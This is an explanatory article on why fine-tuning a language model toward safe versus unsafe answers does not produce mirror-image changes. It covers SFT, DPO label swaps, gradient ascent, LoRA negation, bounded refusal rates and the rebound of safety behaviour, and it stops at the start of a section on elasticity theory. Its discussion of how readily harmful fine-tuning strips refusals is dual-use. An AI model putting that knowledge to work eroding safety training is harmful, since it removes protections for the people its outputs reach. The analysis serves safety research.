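# Why opposite fine-tuning directions on one dataset give non-opposite behavioral changes

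## What makes two fine-tuning runs opposite

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers use it to make a model decline harmful requests, but anyone with a copy of the model can also use it to make the model comply with them. The two kinds of training can share prompts, software and settings and differ only in the answers. Researchers have measured the changes that each kind makes inside a model and found that they are far from exact opposites. Fine-tuned models also tend to return quickly to their earlier behavior when someone trains them the other way, an effect known as rebound. Researchers use "opposite" in several senses, and how surprising these findings are depends on which sense is meant.

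Suppose a user asks a model how to get into a neighbor's house without a key. A safe answer declines and suggests calling the neighbor, while an unsafe answer explains how to get in. We train one copy of the model on the safe answer and another on the unsafe answer, keeping everything else the same. Compared with the original model, are the changes in the two copies equal and opposite?

### How the training works

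A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that fix how probable each possible answer to a prompt is. The loss is a single number for how badly the model does on the training data, and the gradient records how the loss would change if each weight grew a little. Training repeats one move many times: compute the gradient, then shift all the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. With $\theta$ for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step (the learning rate), the move is

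$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta).$$

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the loss is the negative log-probability of a given target answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, so lowering the loss makes that answer more likely. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that minimizing this loss amounts to bringing the model's distribution of answers as close as possible to the dataset's. Each SFT run therefore moves the model toward the distribution of answers in its training data. The starting model may not lie midway between the distribution of safe answers and the distribution of unsafe ones.

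Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, uses both answers at once. It raises the probability of a preferred answer $y_w$ relative to a rejected answer $y_l$, and it measures both against a fixed reference model, usually the model as it was before training. Write $m$ for the margin by which training has moved the model toward the preferred answer:

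$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and the constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the method discourages drift from the reference. The loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The gradient weights each example by $\sigma(-m)$, which is large while the model ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks once it ranks the pair correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting can make the model degenerate.

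Either loss works with full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, or with LoRA, a method that trains far fewer weights. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds to it the product $BA$ of two much smaller matrices, which are all that training changes. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, this cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so their product is zero and the model starts out unchanged. Reversing a LoRA change means changing the sign of the product. Changing the signs of both $A$ and $B$ leaves the product the same, so comparisons between LoRA runs should use the products.

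### Four operations that share a name

Four procedures go by the name of "the opposite" of a training run.

| Operation | Original | Opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the other answer | minimize $-\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{safe}})$ | minimize $-\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{unsafe}})$ |
| Swapping preferred and rejected answers | minimize $-\log\sigma(m)$ | minimize $-\log\sigma(-m)$ |
| Reversing the sign of the loss (gradient ascent) | minimize $L$ | minimize $-L$ |
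| Subtracting a finished weight change (negation) | $\theta_0 + \tau$ | $\theta_0 - \tau$ |

Training on the other answer makes one particular text more likely, but gradient ascent only makes a particular text less likely, without specifying where the lost probability should go. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect" that occurs when the penalized answer was already improbable. Gradient ascent then also lowers the probability of nearly all the alternatives and raises the probability of the answer the model already favored. If a model would refuse the question about the neighbor's house in its own words, gradient ascent on the unsafe answer would mostly reinforce those words, whereas SFT on the safe answer would teach the dataset's wording.

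In DPO, swapping the two answers is equivalent to reversing the sign of the loss only at the first step. The model still equals its reference then, so $m$ is zero and every example has a weight of one half under either labeling. After that, an example's weight with swapped labels is $\sigma(m)$, which shrinks as the model learns the new preference. With the original labels and a reversed sign, the weight is still $\sigma(-m)$, which grows toward 1 as the model moves away from the originally preferred answer. The sign-reversed loss also has no lower bound, whereas the swapped loss cannot fall below zero.

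Negation subtracts a task vector from the model's starting weights, with no further training. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro et al., 2022) defines the task vector $\tau$ as the fine-tuned weights minus the starting weights, so adding it would give the fine-tuned model. Subtracting it acts on everything the original run changed. If unsafe training also made the answers longer or more informal, negation also pushes toward shorter, more formal answers.

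Ilharco and colleagues compared three of the four as ways to reduce toxic text from one model, GPT-2 Large. The original model produced toxic text in 4.8 percent of its outputs and had a perplexity of 16.4 on encyclopedia text (lower perplexity means better prediction). Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments reduced toxicity to 1.8 percent, with a perplexity of 17.2. Negating the weight change from training on toxic comments reduced toxicity to 0.8 percent, with a perplexity of 16.9. Gradient ascent on the toxic comments reduced toxicity to 0.0 percent but raised perplexity above ten billion, so the model no longer worked as a language model. Each method could be called the opposite of training on toxic text, yet the resulting models differed. However, the toxic and non-toxic comments were separate texts rather than alternative answers to the same prompts, so some of the difference between non-toxic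 fine-tuning and negation may come from the data.

The second run also needs a starting point. It can start from the original model, as the first run did, or from the model the first run produced, with the aim of returning to the original model. A perfect mirror image in the first setup and a perfect return in the second would both produce a second weight change that is the exact negative of the first. When the reversal is imperfect, the two setups test different things, and a result about one does not carry over to the other.

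### Opposite in weights and opposite in outputs

Each setting of all the weights can count as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the model has weights. This is weight space, and a weight change is an arrow in it. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two arrows $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two weight changes is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in exactly opposite directions, in which case they are called antipodal. It doesn't depend on length, so a short weight change and a long one can be antipodal.

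Two random weight changes in a large model are almost exactly at right angles, unlike random directions in two or three dimensions. If a random vector in $d$ dimensions has length one, the squares of its coordinates sum to 1, so each square averages $1/d$. The vector's cosine with any fixed direction is its coordinate along that direction, so the cosine's typical size is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or roughly 0.00001 for a model with eight billion weights. A cosine near 0 between two weight changes is therefore what chance alone would give, and it doesn't mean they are halfway to opposite.

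By the same arithmetic, a cosine of −0.05 would be thousands of times further from zero than expected for random directions, but real weight changes are not random. LoRA confines them to few directions, and any two runs may share a drift unrelated to safety. It is fairer to compare the cosine with those between other training runs. Ilharco and colleagues compared task vectors from image models trained on different tasks and found most of them close to orthogonal, with the largest similarities between related tasks such as two kinds of digit recognition. For safe and unsafe training, the most useful comparison would be between two runs trained toward the same answers that differ only in their random seed.

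A small negative cosine between two weight changes can also matter more for behavior than its size suggests, because a model is more sensitive to some directions than to others. When Ilharco and colleagues added a random vector as large as the toxic weight change to GPT-2 Large, toxicity and perplexity did not change. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) kept only the part of a harmful fine-tuning weight change that lay along the leading directions of an earlier alignment change. The resulting model was somewhat more harmful than one that kept an equally large part along random directions. The same directions also amplified mathematical skill, so the model seems to be sensitive to them in general. If two weight changes oppose each other in just those directions, their effects on behavior could conflict even when their overall cosine is near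 zero.

Ponkshe and colleagues also compare subspaces, or whole sets of directions, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The overlap expected by chance is the larger subspace's number of dimensions divided by that of the surrounding space, so two 400-dimensional subspaces of a 4,000-dimensional space have an expected overlap of 0.1. A weight change and its exact negative span the same subspace and therefore have an overlap of 1, so a high overlap doesn't show whether two weight changes reinforce or oppose each other.

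Users see only a model's answers, so two training runs can be compared in function space, where each point assigns a probability to every answer to every prompt. Two runs from the same start are opposite in this space if they change the log-probability of every answer by the same amount but with opposite signs. No two real changes can meet this definition exactly. Suppose the neighbor question has two possible answers, and the model gives the safe one 90 percent and the unsafe one 10 percent. Safe training moves them to 99 and 1. This makes the unsafe answer ten times less likely, so the opposite change would make it ten times more likely, or 100 percent, and would lower the safe answer to about 82 percent. These add up to 182 percent, which is impossible for probabilities. The mismatch is negligible for very small changes, and it disappears if one compares odds instead. Safe training raised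 the odds of a safe answer from 9:1 to 99:1, a factor of 11. Dividing the original odds by 11 gives a model that answers safely about 45 percent of the time.

The link between the two spaces is tight only over short distances. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, uses an equation from Ren and Sutherland for how one training step on prompt $x$ and answer $y$ changes the log-probabilities of answers to another prompt $x'$:

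$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') = -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x',x)\, G(x,y) + O(\eta^2)$$

$G$ describes how the training answer pushes the model's outputs for $x$. $K$ measures how much a weight change made for $x$ also affects the outputs for $x'$, and $A$ converts the result into log-probabilities. If the sign of $G$ flips, so does the main term, so one tiny step and its reverse have nearly opposite effects on the model's outputs as well as its weights. The remainder grows with the square of the step size and does not flip. Fine-tuning takes many such steps, and $A$, $K$ and $G$ all change along the way.

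### Three senses of "reversible"

Anyone who kept the old weights can easily restore them. With LoRA, keeping the small matrices is enough, since, as Hu and colleagues note, subtracting $BA$ recovers $W_0$. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model from a stranger usually has neither the old weights nor the matrices. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study that situation in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*. They merge each finished LoRA change into the model before the next round of training, so the other side has to work from the merged model.

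A weaker requirement is that the measured behavior return. Ji and Wang's group formally defines this as "inverse alignment". A model starts as $p_{\theta_0}$, undergoes alignment on one dataset, and then undergoes some operation with a much smaller dataset. The operation counts as inverse alignment if the final model lies within a chosen distance $\epsilon$ of $p_{\theta_0}$ on some measure of behavior. Whether an operation qualifies therefore depends on the measure. Zhang and colleagues use the share of 1,900 unsafe questions that a model answers unsafely, as judged by a majority of three other models. Two models can have the same score and still differ in tone, general ability, or how they treat questions outside the test.

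The third sense concerns how a model responds to later training. Two models may refuse equally often now, yet training on a few unsafe examples may make one stop refusing while the other continues. Only further training can reveal this difference. Rebound belongs here because it describes how fast a model changes when it is trained again. Restoring the exact weights also restores the behavior and the response to later training, provided that training uses the same settings, but restoring the behavior guarantees neither the old weights nor the old response. When Zhang and colleagues call the two directions of training "not reversible", they mean that unsafety scores drift over repeated rounds. That is a claim about behavior and later training, and it leaves open whether anyone could recover the original weights.

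### Where the safe and unsafe answers come from

A clean test of the mirror image needs paired data, in which each prompt has both a safe and an unsafe answer. The dataset used most often in this research only partly meets that requirement. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) collected prompts that people had written to provoke harmful output, had an early instruction-following model called Alpaca-7B answer each one several times, and paid crowdworkers to label the results. A question-answer pair counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 harm categories. The larger release holds 99,734 distinct pairs for 16,851 prompts, or about six answers per prompt. About 45 percent of the labels are "safe". Annotators agreed on the safety label about 82 percent of the time, so a fair number of examples are probably mislabeled.

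BeaverTails labels each question-answer pair as safe or unsafe, so splitting the dataset by label produces two subsets with different prompts. A prompt with only unsafe answers, for example, appears only in the unsafe subset. Training one model on each subset therefore changes the questions as well as the answers, unless the researcher first removes every prompt that doesn't have both a safe and an unsafe answer.

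Ponkshe and colleagues deliberately used different data for the safe and unsafe runs, to ensure that any similarity between the weight changes did not come from shared text. They trained base models on the safe-labeled part of BeaverTails, then trained the resulting models, along with ordinary aligned models, on 4,000 unsafe examples. This design suits their question of whether safety occupies its own region of weight space, but it makes it harder to test whether opposite training produces opposite weight changes, because the different prompts and starting points could each move the cosine between the changes away from −1.

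Preference datasets look more promising because each prompt comes with two answers, but the preferred answer is often unsafe or the rejected one safe. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, provide 166,800 such comparisons from a dataset related to BeaverTails, with a safety label for each answer. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used GPT-4o-mini to judge the safety of answers in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 from HH-RLHF, an older Anthropic dataset. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2 percent of the preferred answers were unsafe, since annotators had only picked the less harmful of two. In HH-RLHF, 87.2 percent of the rejected answers were safe, because annotators often rejected an answer for being less helpful. At these rates, at most about 14,000 of the 92,840 pairs, or 15 percent, can have had a safe preferred answer and an unsafe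 rejected one. Swapping the labels on the unfiltered data would mostly teach a model to prefer one unsafe answer to another, or one safe answer to another.

Zhang and colleagues built MisQA, a set of 390 unsafe questions, each paired with a checked safe answer and a checked unsafe one. In their main experiments, they use it only to make models unsafe and restore safety with samples from other datasets, reasoning that a defender would not know what data an attacker had used. They swap the safe and unsafe answers to the same questions only in a supplementary experiment, with one model and one training method.

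Even there, the two directions differ in more than their sign. The safe answers in MisQA are refusals, which tend to follow a template, while the unsafe answers have to address the particulars of each question. A model can learn to refuse from a few repeated phrases, but it can't learn to comply with 390 different requests that way. Holding the prompts fixed removes one source of asymmetry but not this one, which comes from the answers.

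## What the mathematics predicts when a training target is reversed

Even if safe and unsafe answers matched in length, style and variety, training the same starting model on one or the other would rarely produce exactly opposite changes in behavior. Part of the reason is purely mathematical and can be shown with models that have only two or three possible answers.

### Odd and even parts of an effect

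Let $f(\theta)$ be any measurement of a model's behavior, such as the share of harmful requests it refuses. Taylor's theorem approximates what happens to $f$ when someone adds a small weight change $\tau$ to the starting weights $\theta_0$, or subtracts it:

$$f(\theta_0+\tau)-f(\theta_0) = g\cdot\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}\tau^\top H\tau + \dots$$

$$f(\theta_0-\tau)-f(\theta_0) = -g\cdot\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}\tau^\top H\tau - \dots$$

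Here $g$ is the gradient of $f$ at the start, and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes from point to point. Reversing $\tau$ flips the sign of the first-order term. The second-order term contains $\tau$ twice, so the two minus signs cancel and the term stays the same. If we add the effects of $\tau$ and $-\tau$, the first-order terms cancel and $\tau^\top H\tau$ remains.

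The same split works for changes of any size, without an approximation. Define the odd part $O$ and the even part $E$ of the effect as

$$O = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[f(\theta_0+\tau)-f(\theta_0-\tau)\right], \qquad E = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[f(\theta_0+\tau)+f(\theta_0-\tau)\right]-f(\theta_0).$$

Adding $\tau$ changes the behavior by $E+O$, and subtracting it changes the behavior by $E-O$. The two effects are opposite only if the even part, $E$, is zero. For small changes, halving $\tau$ roughly halves the odd part, $O$, and quarters $E$, so a very small edit looks much more reversible than a large one.

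*Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports results for GPT-2 at all three points: as released, with a LoRA change from training on toxic comments added, and with the same change subtracted. The shares of toxic outputs were 5.8, 34.3 and 0.1 percent, respectively. Adding the change raised toxicity by 28.5 points and subtracting it lowered toxicity by 5.7, which gives an odd part of 17.1 points and an even part of 11.4. Perplexity got worse both times, from 16.44 to 17.00 and to 16.67, so its even part (about 0.4) was more than twice its odd part. One would expect this of general ability, because a released model already predicts ordinary text about as well as it can, so $g$ is close to zero for perplexity and a move in either direction makes predictions worse.

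All this assumes that the second weight change is exactly $-\tau$. Subtracting $\tau$ guarantees this, but a second training run can produce a different change. How close that change comes to $-\tau$ depends on the loss.

### Supervised fine-tuning on opposite answers

A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, work out what one step of SFT does to the logits $z$ in a simplified model that trains only its last layer:

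$$z \leftarrow z + \eta'\,(e_y - p)$$

The vector $p$ holds the current probabilities, $e_y$ is 1 for the target token and 0 everywhere else, and $\eta'$ is the learning rate scaled by the size of the model's internal representation of the prompt. Each logit changes in proportion to its value in $e_y$ minus its current probability.

Suppose a reply can begin in only three ways: by refusing, by complying, or with something else. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* also looks only at the first token, because the one-step equation applies to it directly. The table gives the updates toward refusing and toward complying for three starting models, with $\eta' = 1$.

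| Start (refuse, comply, other) | Update toward refusing | Update toward complying | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.10, −0.05, −0.05 | −0.90, 0.95, −0.05 | −0.84 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50, −0.50, 0 | −0.50, 0.50, 0 | −1 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 0.95, −0.05, −0.90 | −0.05, 0.95, −0.90 | +0.42 |

The model in the first row already refuses, so it has little left to learn from refusals. Its update toward complying is about eleven times as long as its update toward refusing (1.31 against 0.12), and the angle between them is well below 180 degrees. In the last row, the two updates point in broadly the same direction because both runs first have to make other responses less likely. A chat model with safety training resembles the first row. A base model, which has only learned to continue text, may be closer to the last, since it might respond to a question with more questions.

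The sum of the two updates is $e_{\text{refuse}} + e_{\text{comply}} - 2p$. It is zero only when the model splits its probability evenly between the two answers and gives none to any other, as in the middle row. If there were only two possible answers, the updates would always point in opposite directions, though usually with different lengths. A third option allows the angle between them to be less than 180°.

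Training toward one answer can also make its opposite more likely. One step toward refusing from the last row raises refusal from 5 to 24 percent, but it also raises compliance from 5 to 9 percent, because the probability of "other" drops from 90 to 67 percent and both remaining answers gain. Ren and Sutherland saw something similar in real models, where SFT on preferred answers at first slightly raised the probability of the rejected answers to the same prompts. They gave a different explanation, that the model treats the two answers as similar text.

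These are cosines between logit updates. They are the same for the last layer's weights, because each weight update there is the logit update multiplied by the same representation of the prompt, but they need not be the same for earlier layers. Real answers also have many tokens, and after the first one the two runs train on different contexts. One run learns how to continue a refusal, and the other learns how to continue a set of instructions. The loss does not force the updates from these later tokens to oppose each other. If, in the first row, the later tokens add to each run an update of length 1 at right angles to everything else, the overall cosine goes from −0.84 to −0.08. A cosine near zero between two SFT runs is therefore compatible with strongly opposed updates on whether to refuse, combined with a lot of unrelated updates on what to write next.

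### DPO with swapped labels

DPO comes much closer to a true mirror image. From the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derived, one step on a single pair of answers changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,d(\theta), \qquad d(\theta) = \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x).$$

Swapping the labels reverses the sign of both $d$ and the margin $m$, so the step becomes

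$$\Delta\theta_{\text{swapped}} = -\eta\beta\,\sigma(m)\,d(\theta).$$

At the start, both weights are one half for every pair, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) also shows. The first steps of the two runs are therefore equal in length, and their cosine is exactly −1. For one-token answers, the starting probabilities cancel out of $d$, so they do not matter as they do in SFT. $d$ raises the refusing logit, lowers the complying logit by the same amount, and leaves the "other" logit unchanged.

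The gap that opens between $\sigma(-m)$ and $\sigma(m)$ does not make the symmetry fail at the second step. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyzes a log-linear model, whose logits are weighted sums of fixed features. There $d$ is a constant vector $v$, the difference between the features of the two answers. Swapping a pair's labels changes its gradient by $\beta v$ whatever the model's weights are, because $\sigma(m)$ and $\sigma(-m)$ always add to 1.

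Suppose that in such a model one run has reached $\theta_{\text{ref}}+u$ and the swapped run has reached $\theta_{\text{ref}}-u$. Measured with the original labels, their margins are $\beta u\cdot v$ and $-\beta u\cdot v$. The first run weights the pair by $\sigma(-\beta u\cdot v)$, and the second, which uses $\sigma(m)$, gives it the same weight. Their next steps are therefore exact negatives again, and so are all later steps. Both runs slow down at the same rate as each fits its own labels. For a log-linear model, DPO with swapped labels therefore produces equal and opposite changes in the weights, and in the log-odds between any two answers, after any number of steps.

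This symmetry creates an ambiguity for methods that repair bad labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each comparison a reliability between 0 (reversed) and 1 (correct) and estimates it along with the model. Negating every label and replacing each reliability $w$ with $1-w$ leaves the objective unchanged. The method defaults to the original labels rather than their reversals only because it starts from an ordinary DPO fit.

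Neural networks break the symmetry because $d$ depends on $\theta$. After the first step the two models stand on either side of the reference, at $\theta_{\text{ref}} \pm s\,d_0$, where $d_0$ is the value of $d$ at the start and $s = \eta\beta/2$. They compute their second gradients in different places. If $H_r$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the log-ratio $\log \pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)$, the two weight changes after two steps no longer cancel but sum to approximately

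$$2s^2 H_r\, d_0.$$

This leftover is tiny for a small step, but it accumulates over thousands of steps. Ordinary training choices can add to it. For example, weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which pulls two full fine-tuning runs the same way whatever their labels. The derivation still implies that, at equal and modest amounts of training, weight changes from DPO with swapped labels should be closer to exact opposites than those from SFT on the same two sets of answers.

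### Curvature and the size of steps

Gradient descent and gradient ascent also follow paths that aren't mirror images, even on a simple quadratic loss. Suppose two weights $a$ and $b$ have the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(a^2 + 0.1\,b^2)$, which curves ten times as sharply along $a$ as along $b$. Both runs start at (1, 1) with a learning rate of 0.1. Each step of descent multiplies $a$ by 0.9 and $b$ by 0.99, while each step of ascent multiplies them by 1.1 and 1.01. The first descent step and the first ascent step are exactly opposite.

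After 50 steps, the two displacements are not exact opposites. Descent has reached about (0.005, 0.605) and ascent about (117, 1.64). The cosine between the displacements is −0.93, fairly close to the −1 of exact opposites, but the descent displacement has length 1.07 and the ascent displacement has length 116. Cosine similarity misses most of this difference because it ignores length. Descent has nearly converged along the steep direction and is still moving along the shallow one, while ascent accelerates along the steep direction until its movement along the shallow one is negligible by comparison.

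Someone could instead take 100 steps down and then 100 steps up. Along $a$, one step down and one step up together multiply the value by $0.9 \times 1.1 = 0.99$. The order of the steps doesn't matter, so the value ends at $0.99^{100}$ of its starting value, or about 37 percent. The shallow coordinate returns to 99 percent of its starting value. The round trip therefore ends at about (0.37, 0.99), which differs from the starting point in direction as well as distance.

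The error arises because each backward step uses the gradient at the point where it begins, whereas undoing the forward step would require the gradient at the point where that step began. The right factor would have been $1/0.9$, or about 1.11, rather than 1.1. Smaller steps reduce the error: with a learning rate of 0.01 and 1,000 steps each way, $a$ recovers 90 percent of its starting value. In the limit of infinitely small steps, training becomes gradient flow, a smooth motion that obeys

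$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla L(\theta).$$

Changing the sign of the right-hand side makes the model retrace its path exactly, but in practice small errors grow on the way back. A downhill run of the same total length shrinks $a$ by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so retracing it magnifies any error by that factor. An error of one millionth at the end of the run grows to about 2 percent by the time the model returns to the start. Retracing also requires the original loss with its sign changed. SFT on the unsafe answers minimizes a different loss, so even with infinitely small steps it would not retrace the path of SFT on the safe answers.

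A language model's loss is asymmetric in a different way from a quadratic bowl. SFT on an answer with probability $p$ raises the answer's logit in proportion to $1-p$, so the updates shrink as the model learns. Gradient ascent on the same answer lowers the logit, also in proportion to $1-p$, so the updates grow as $p$ falls and level off near their maximum. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) notes that people use gradient ascent to make a model forget data because they expect it to approximately "revert" the original training. The paper shows that the steps do not shrink once the model has forgotten an example, so the model keeps diverging at a steady rate, and it attributes the collapse that often follows to this divergence.

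### Bounded scores

Even if a training run and its reversal had exactly opposite effects on a model's log-odds of refusing, the refusal rate would change by unequal amounts, because it can't go above 100 percent. A model that refuses 98 percent of harmful requests has odds of 49 to 1 and log-odds of 3.89. Adding 2 to the log-odds brings the rate to 99.7 percent, a gain of 1.7 points. Subtracting 2 brings it to 86.9 percent, a loss of 11.1 points. The odd part of the effect is 6.4 points and the even part is −4.7 points, even though the changes in log-odds were equal and opposite.

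The imbalance depends on the starting rate and the size of the shift. From 50 percent, logit shifts of +2 and −2 change the rate by 38 points each way. From 98 percent, shifts of +0.2 and −0.2 produce nearly symmetric changes of +0.36 and −0.43 points. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derives a general version of this for the probability that a model gives an aligned answer. To first order, a small change to the logits moves that probability in proportion to $p(1-p)$. This factor is 0.25 at 50 percent but only about 0.02 at 98 percent, so small logit changes in either direction barely move a nearly perfect score.

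The gap looks even wider in a finite test. On 200 harmful prompts, the model would comply about 4 times before either shift, 26 times after the shift of −2, and on average about 0.5 times after the shift of +2. A drop from 4 to 0 is hard to distinguish from chance, so a researcher would see large damage from unsafe training and no clear benefit from safe training.

Averages can hide the asymmetry too. A refusal rate of 98 percent might mean that the model refuses every prompt with a probability of 98 percent, or that it almost always refuses 98 prompts out of 100 and almost never refuses the other two. In the first case, a log-odds shift of −2 on every prompt lowers the average by 11 points. In the second, if "almost always" means 99.99 percent of the time and "almost never" means 0.01 percent, the same shift lowers it by less than a tenth of a point. Two models with the same score can therefore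 seem very different in how easily they lose their safety training, even if the training moves their log-odds by the same amount. Measuring log-odds prompt by prompt avoids this problem but requires many sampled answers to each prompt.

### Why pushing an answer down does not raise its opposite

When gradient ascent lowers the probability of an unsafe answer $y$, the most likely of the other answers gets the largest logit increase, whether or not it is the safe one. Gradient ascent reverses the SFT update, so the logits change by $\eta'(p - e_y)$. The penalized answer's logit falls by $\eta'(1-p_y)$, and every other logit rises by $\eta'$ times that answer's current probability.

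In the earlier example, the model refuses 5 percent of the time, complies 5 percent of the time and says something else otherwise. One step of ascent on complying, with $\eta'$ equal to 1, lowers compliance to 0.8 percent and refusal to 2.3 percent, and raises "other" to 97 percent. Refusing is now almost three times as likely as complying, when before they were equally likely, but the model refuses less than half as often. If the same model had started out refusing 90 percent of the time, the step would have raised refusals to 97 percent. Which answer becomes more likely depends on what the model already favored, not on which answer was penalized.

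This is Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect, described earlier. For their simplified one-token model, they prove that the penalized answer always loses probability and that the most likely of the other answers always gains. If the model spreads its probability evenly, all the other answers gain equally, but if it concentrates probability on a few answers, the less likely ones tend to lose, even though the training data didn't penalize them.

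Their numerical example has 50 possible answers, and the model gives seven of them high probability. Penalizing the top answer moves its probability mainly to the other high-probability answers. Penalizing an answer with a probability of about 0.00001 frees almost no probability, but it makes the top answer much more likely and every other answer less likely, including the other high-probability ones.

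DPO pushes one answer up and another down, so the proof does not cover it directly. At the first token, the two answers share the same context and the pushes largely offset each other's side effects, as in the calculation with swapped labels. At later tokens the contexts differ, and squeezing can occur. Ren and Sutherland tested for it in language models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. During DPO, every kind of answer they tracked became less likely, including the preferred ones. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the probability of the model's most likely next token at each position in the preferred answers. The total log-probability of these most likely tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. For comparison, SFT had raised the log-probability of the preferred answers themselves from −130 to −90.

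If squeezing comes from penalizing unlikely answers, then making those answers likely beforehand should weaken it. To test this, they first gave a 1.8-billion-weight model SFT on both the preferred and the rejected answers, and then ran DPO as usual. The most likely tokens gained less probability, and other answers lost it more slowly. After four rounds of DPO, the model beat the ordinarily trained one in 69 percent of comparisons judged by GPT-3.5 and 60 percent of those judged by Claude 3 Haiku. The models are small by current standards, but the intervention is considerably stronger evidence for the mechanism than the curves alone. It also implies that the order of training matters, so penalizing unsafe answers should affect a model that has just learned to give them differently from one that would never give them.

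The DPO loss allows all this because it depends only on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that a model can drive the loss toward its minimum by making the rejected answer ever less likely, without making the preferred one more likely. In their example, the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Raising the preferred answer to 1 would add only $\log 2.5$, about 0.9, to the log-ratio. Lowering the rejected answer to 0.01 adds 2.3, and lowering it further can add more without limit. If someone swaps the labels, the newly preferred answer starts at 0.1 and can add up to 2.3 by rising. Raising the preferred answer can therefore contribute more in one direction of training than in the other, even though the first steps in the two directions are exact opposites.

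Cho and colleagues also argue that the rejected answer dominates training because the slope of the loss grows in proportion to one over the answer's probability as that probability approaches zero. This is true of the slope with respect to the probability, but training changes the probability through the logits. When the probability is small, a small change in a logit changes it by a proportionally small amount, which cancels the growth in the slope and keeps the push on the logit bounded. That push can still be too large. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, traces squeezing to rejected answers to which the model already gives low probability, because DPO's weighting shrinks their push but often not by enough. How much the push-down affects the final behavior is a separate empirical question. *Understanding Negative Learning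 in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) attributes most of DPO's movement toward its targets on familiar data to the push-up.

### Reversing a LoRA change

Negating both LoRA matrices leaves their product unchanged, so it does nothing to the model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues confirmed this on their toxic version of GPT-2. With both matrices negated, the model still produced toxic text 34.3 percent of the time, as before. With only $B$ negated, the figure was the 0.1 percent given earlier. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a more general rule that, for any invertible matrix $g$ of the right size, $Bg^{-1}$ and $gA$ have the same product as $B$ and $A$. Negating both matrices is the case where $g = -I$.

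Suppose two LoRA runs start from the same random $A$, and their gradients for the full weight matrix are exactly opposite throughout, as they would be for DPO with swapped labels in the log-linear case. The two runs then learn the same $A$ and opposite $B$. The gradient for $B$ is the full gradient multiplied by $A$, so it has the opposite sign in the second run. The gradient for $A$ is the full gradient multiplied by $B$. Both of these change sign, so their product is the same in both runs.

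The cosine between two runs is misleading if it is computed from the concatenated entries of $B$ and $A$. If $A$ has twice the norm of $B$, two mirror-image runs that differ only in the sign of $B$ have a cosine of $(4-1)/(4+1)$, or +0.6, even though the cosine between their products is −1. If two runs differ in the sign of both matrices, the cosine between the concatenated entries is −1 even though the models are identical.

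## Theories of why trained behavior falls back

The calculations so far used only the starting model's probabilities and gradients, not its training history. But a chat model is trained first on an enormous amount of general text and then on a far smaller set of examples of safe behavior. Four theories could explain why such a model loses its safe behavior more easily than it gained it. They differ on the cause and on where the model ends up.

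### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji and colleagues base their theory on the link between prediction and compression. A model that gives the next token a probability of 1/8 can encode that token in three bits, so lowering the training loss is the same task as compressing the training data. The paper represents a dataset as a tree in which each answer is a path and each branch carries the share of answers that pass through it. A model of limited size captures only the top layers of the tree, and the theory assumes it compresses those layers as well as possible. When a model trains on several datasets together, each branch's share is its average across the datasets, weighted by their sizes.

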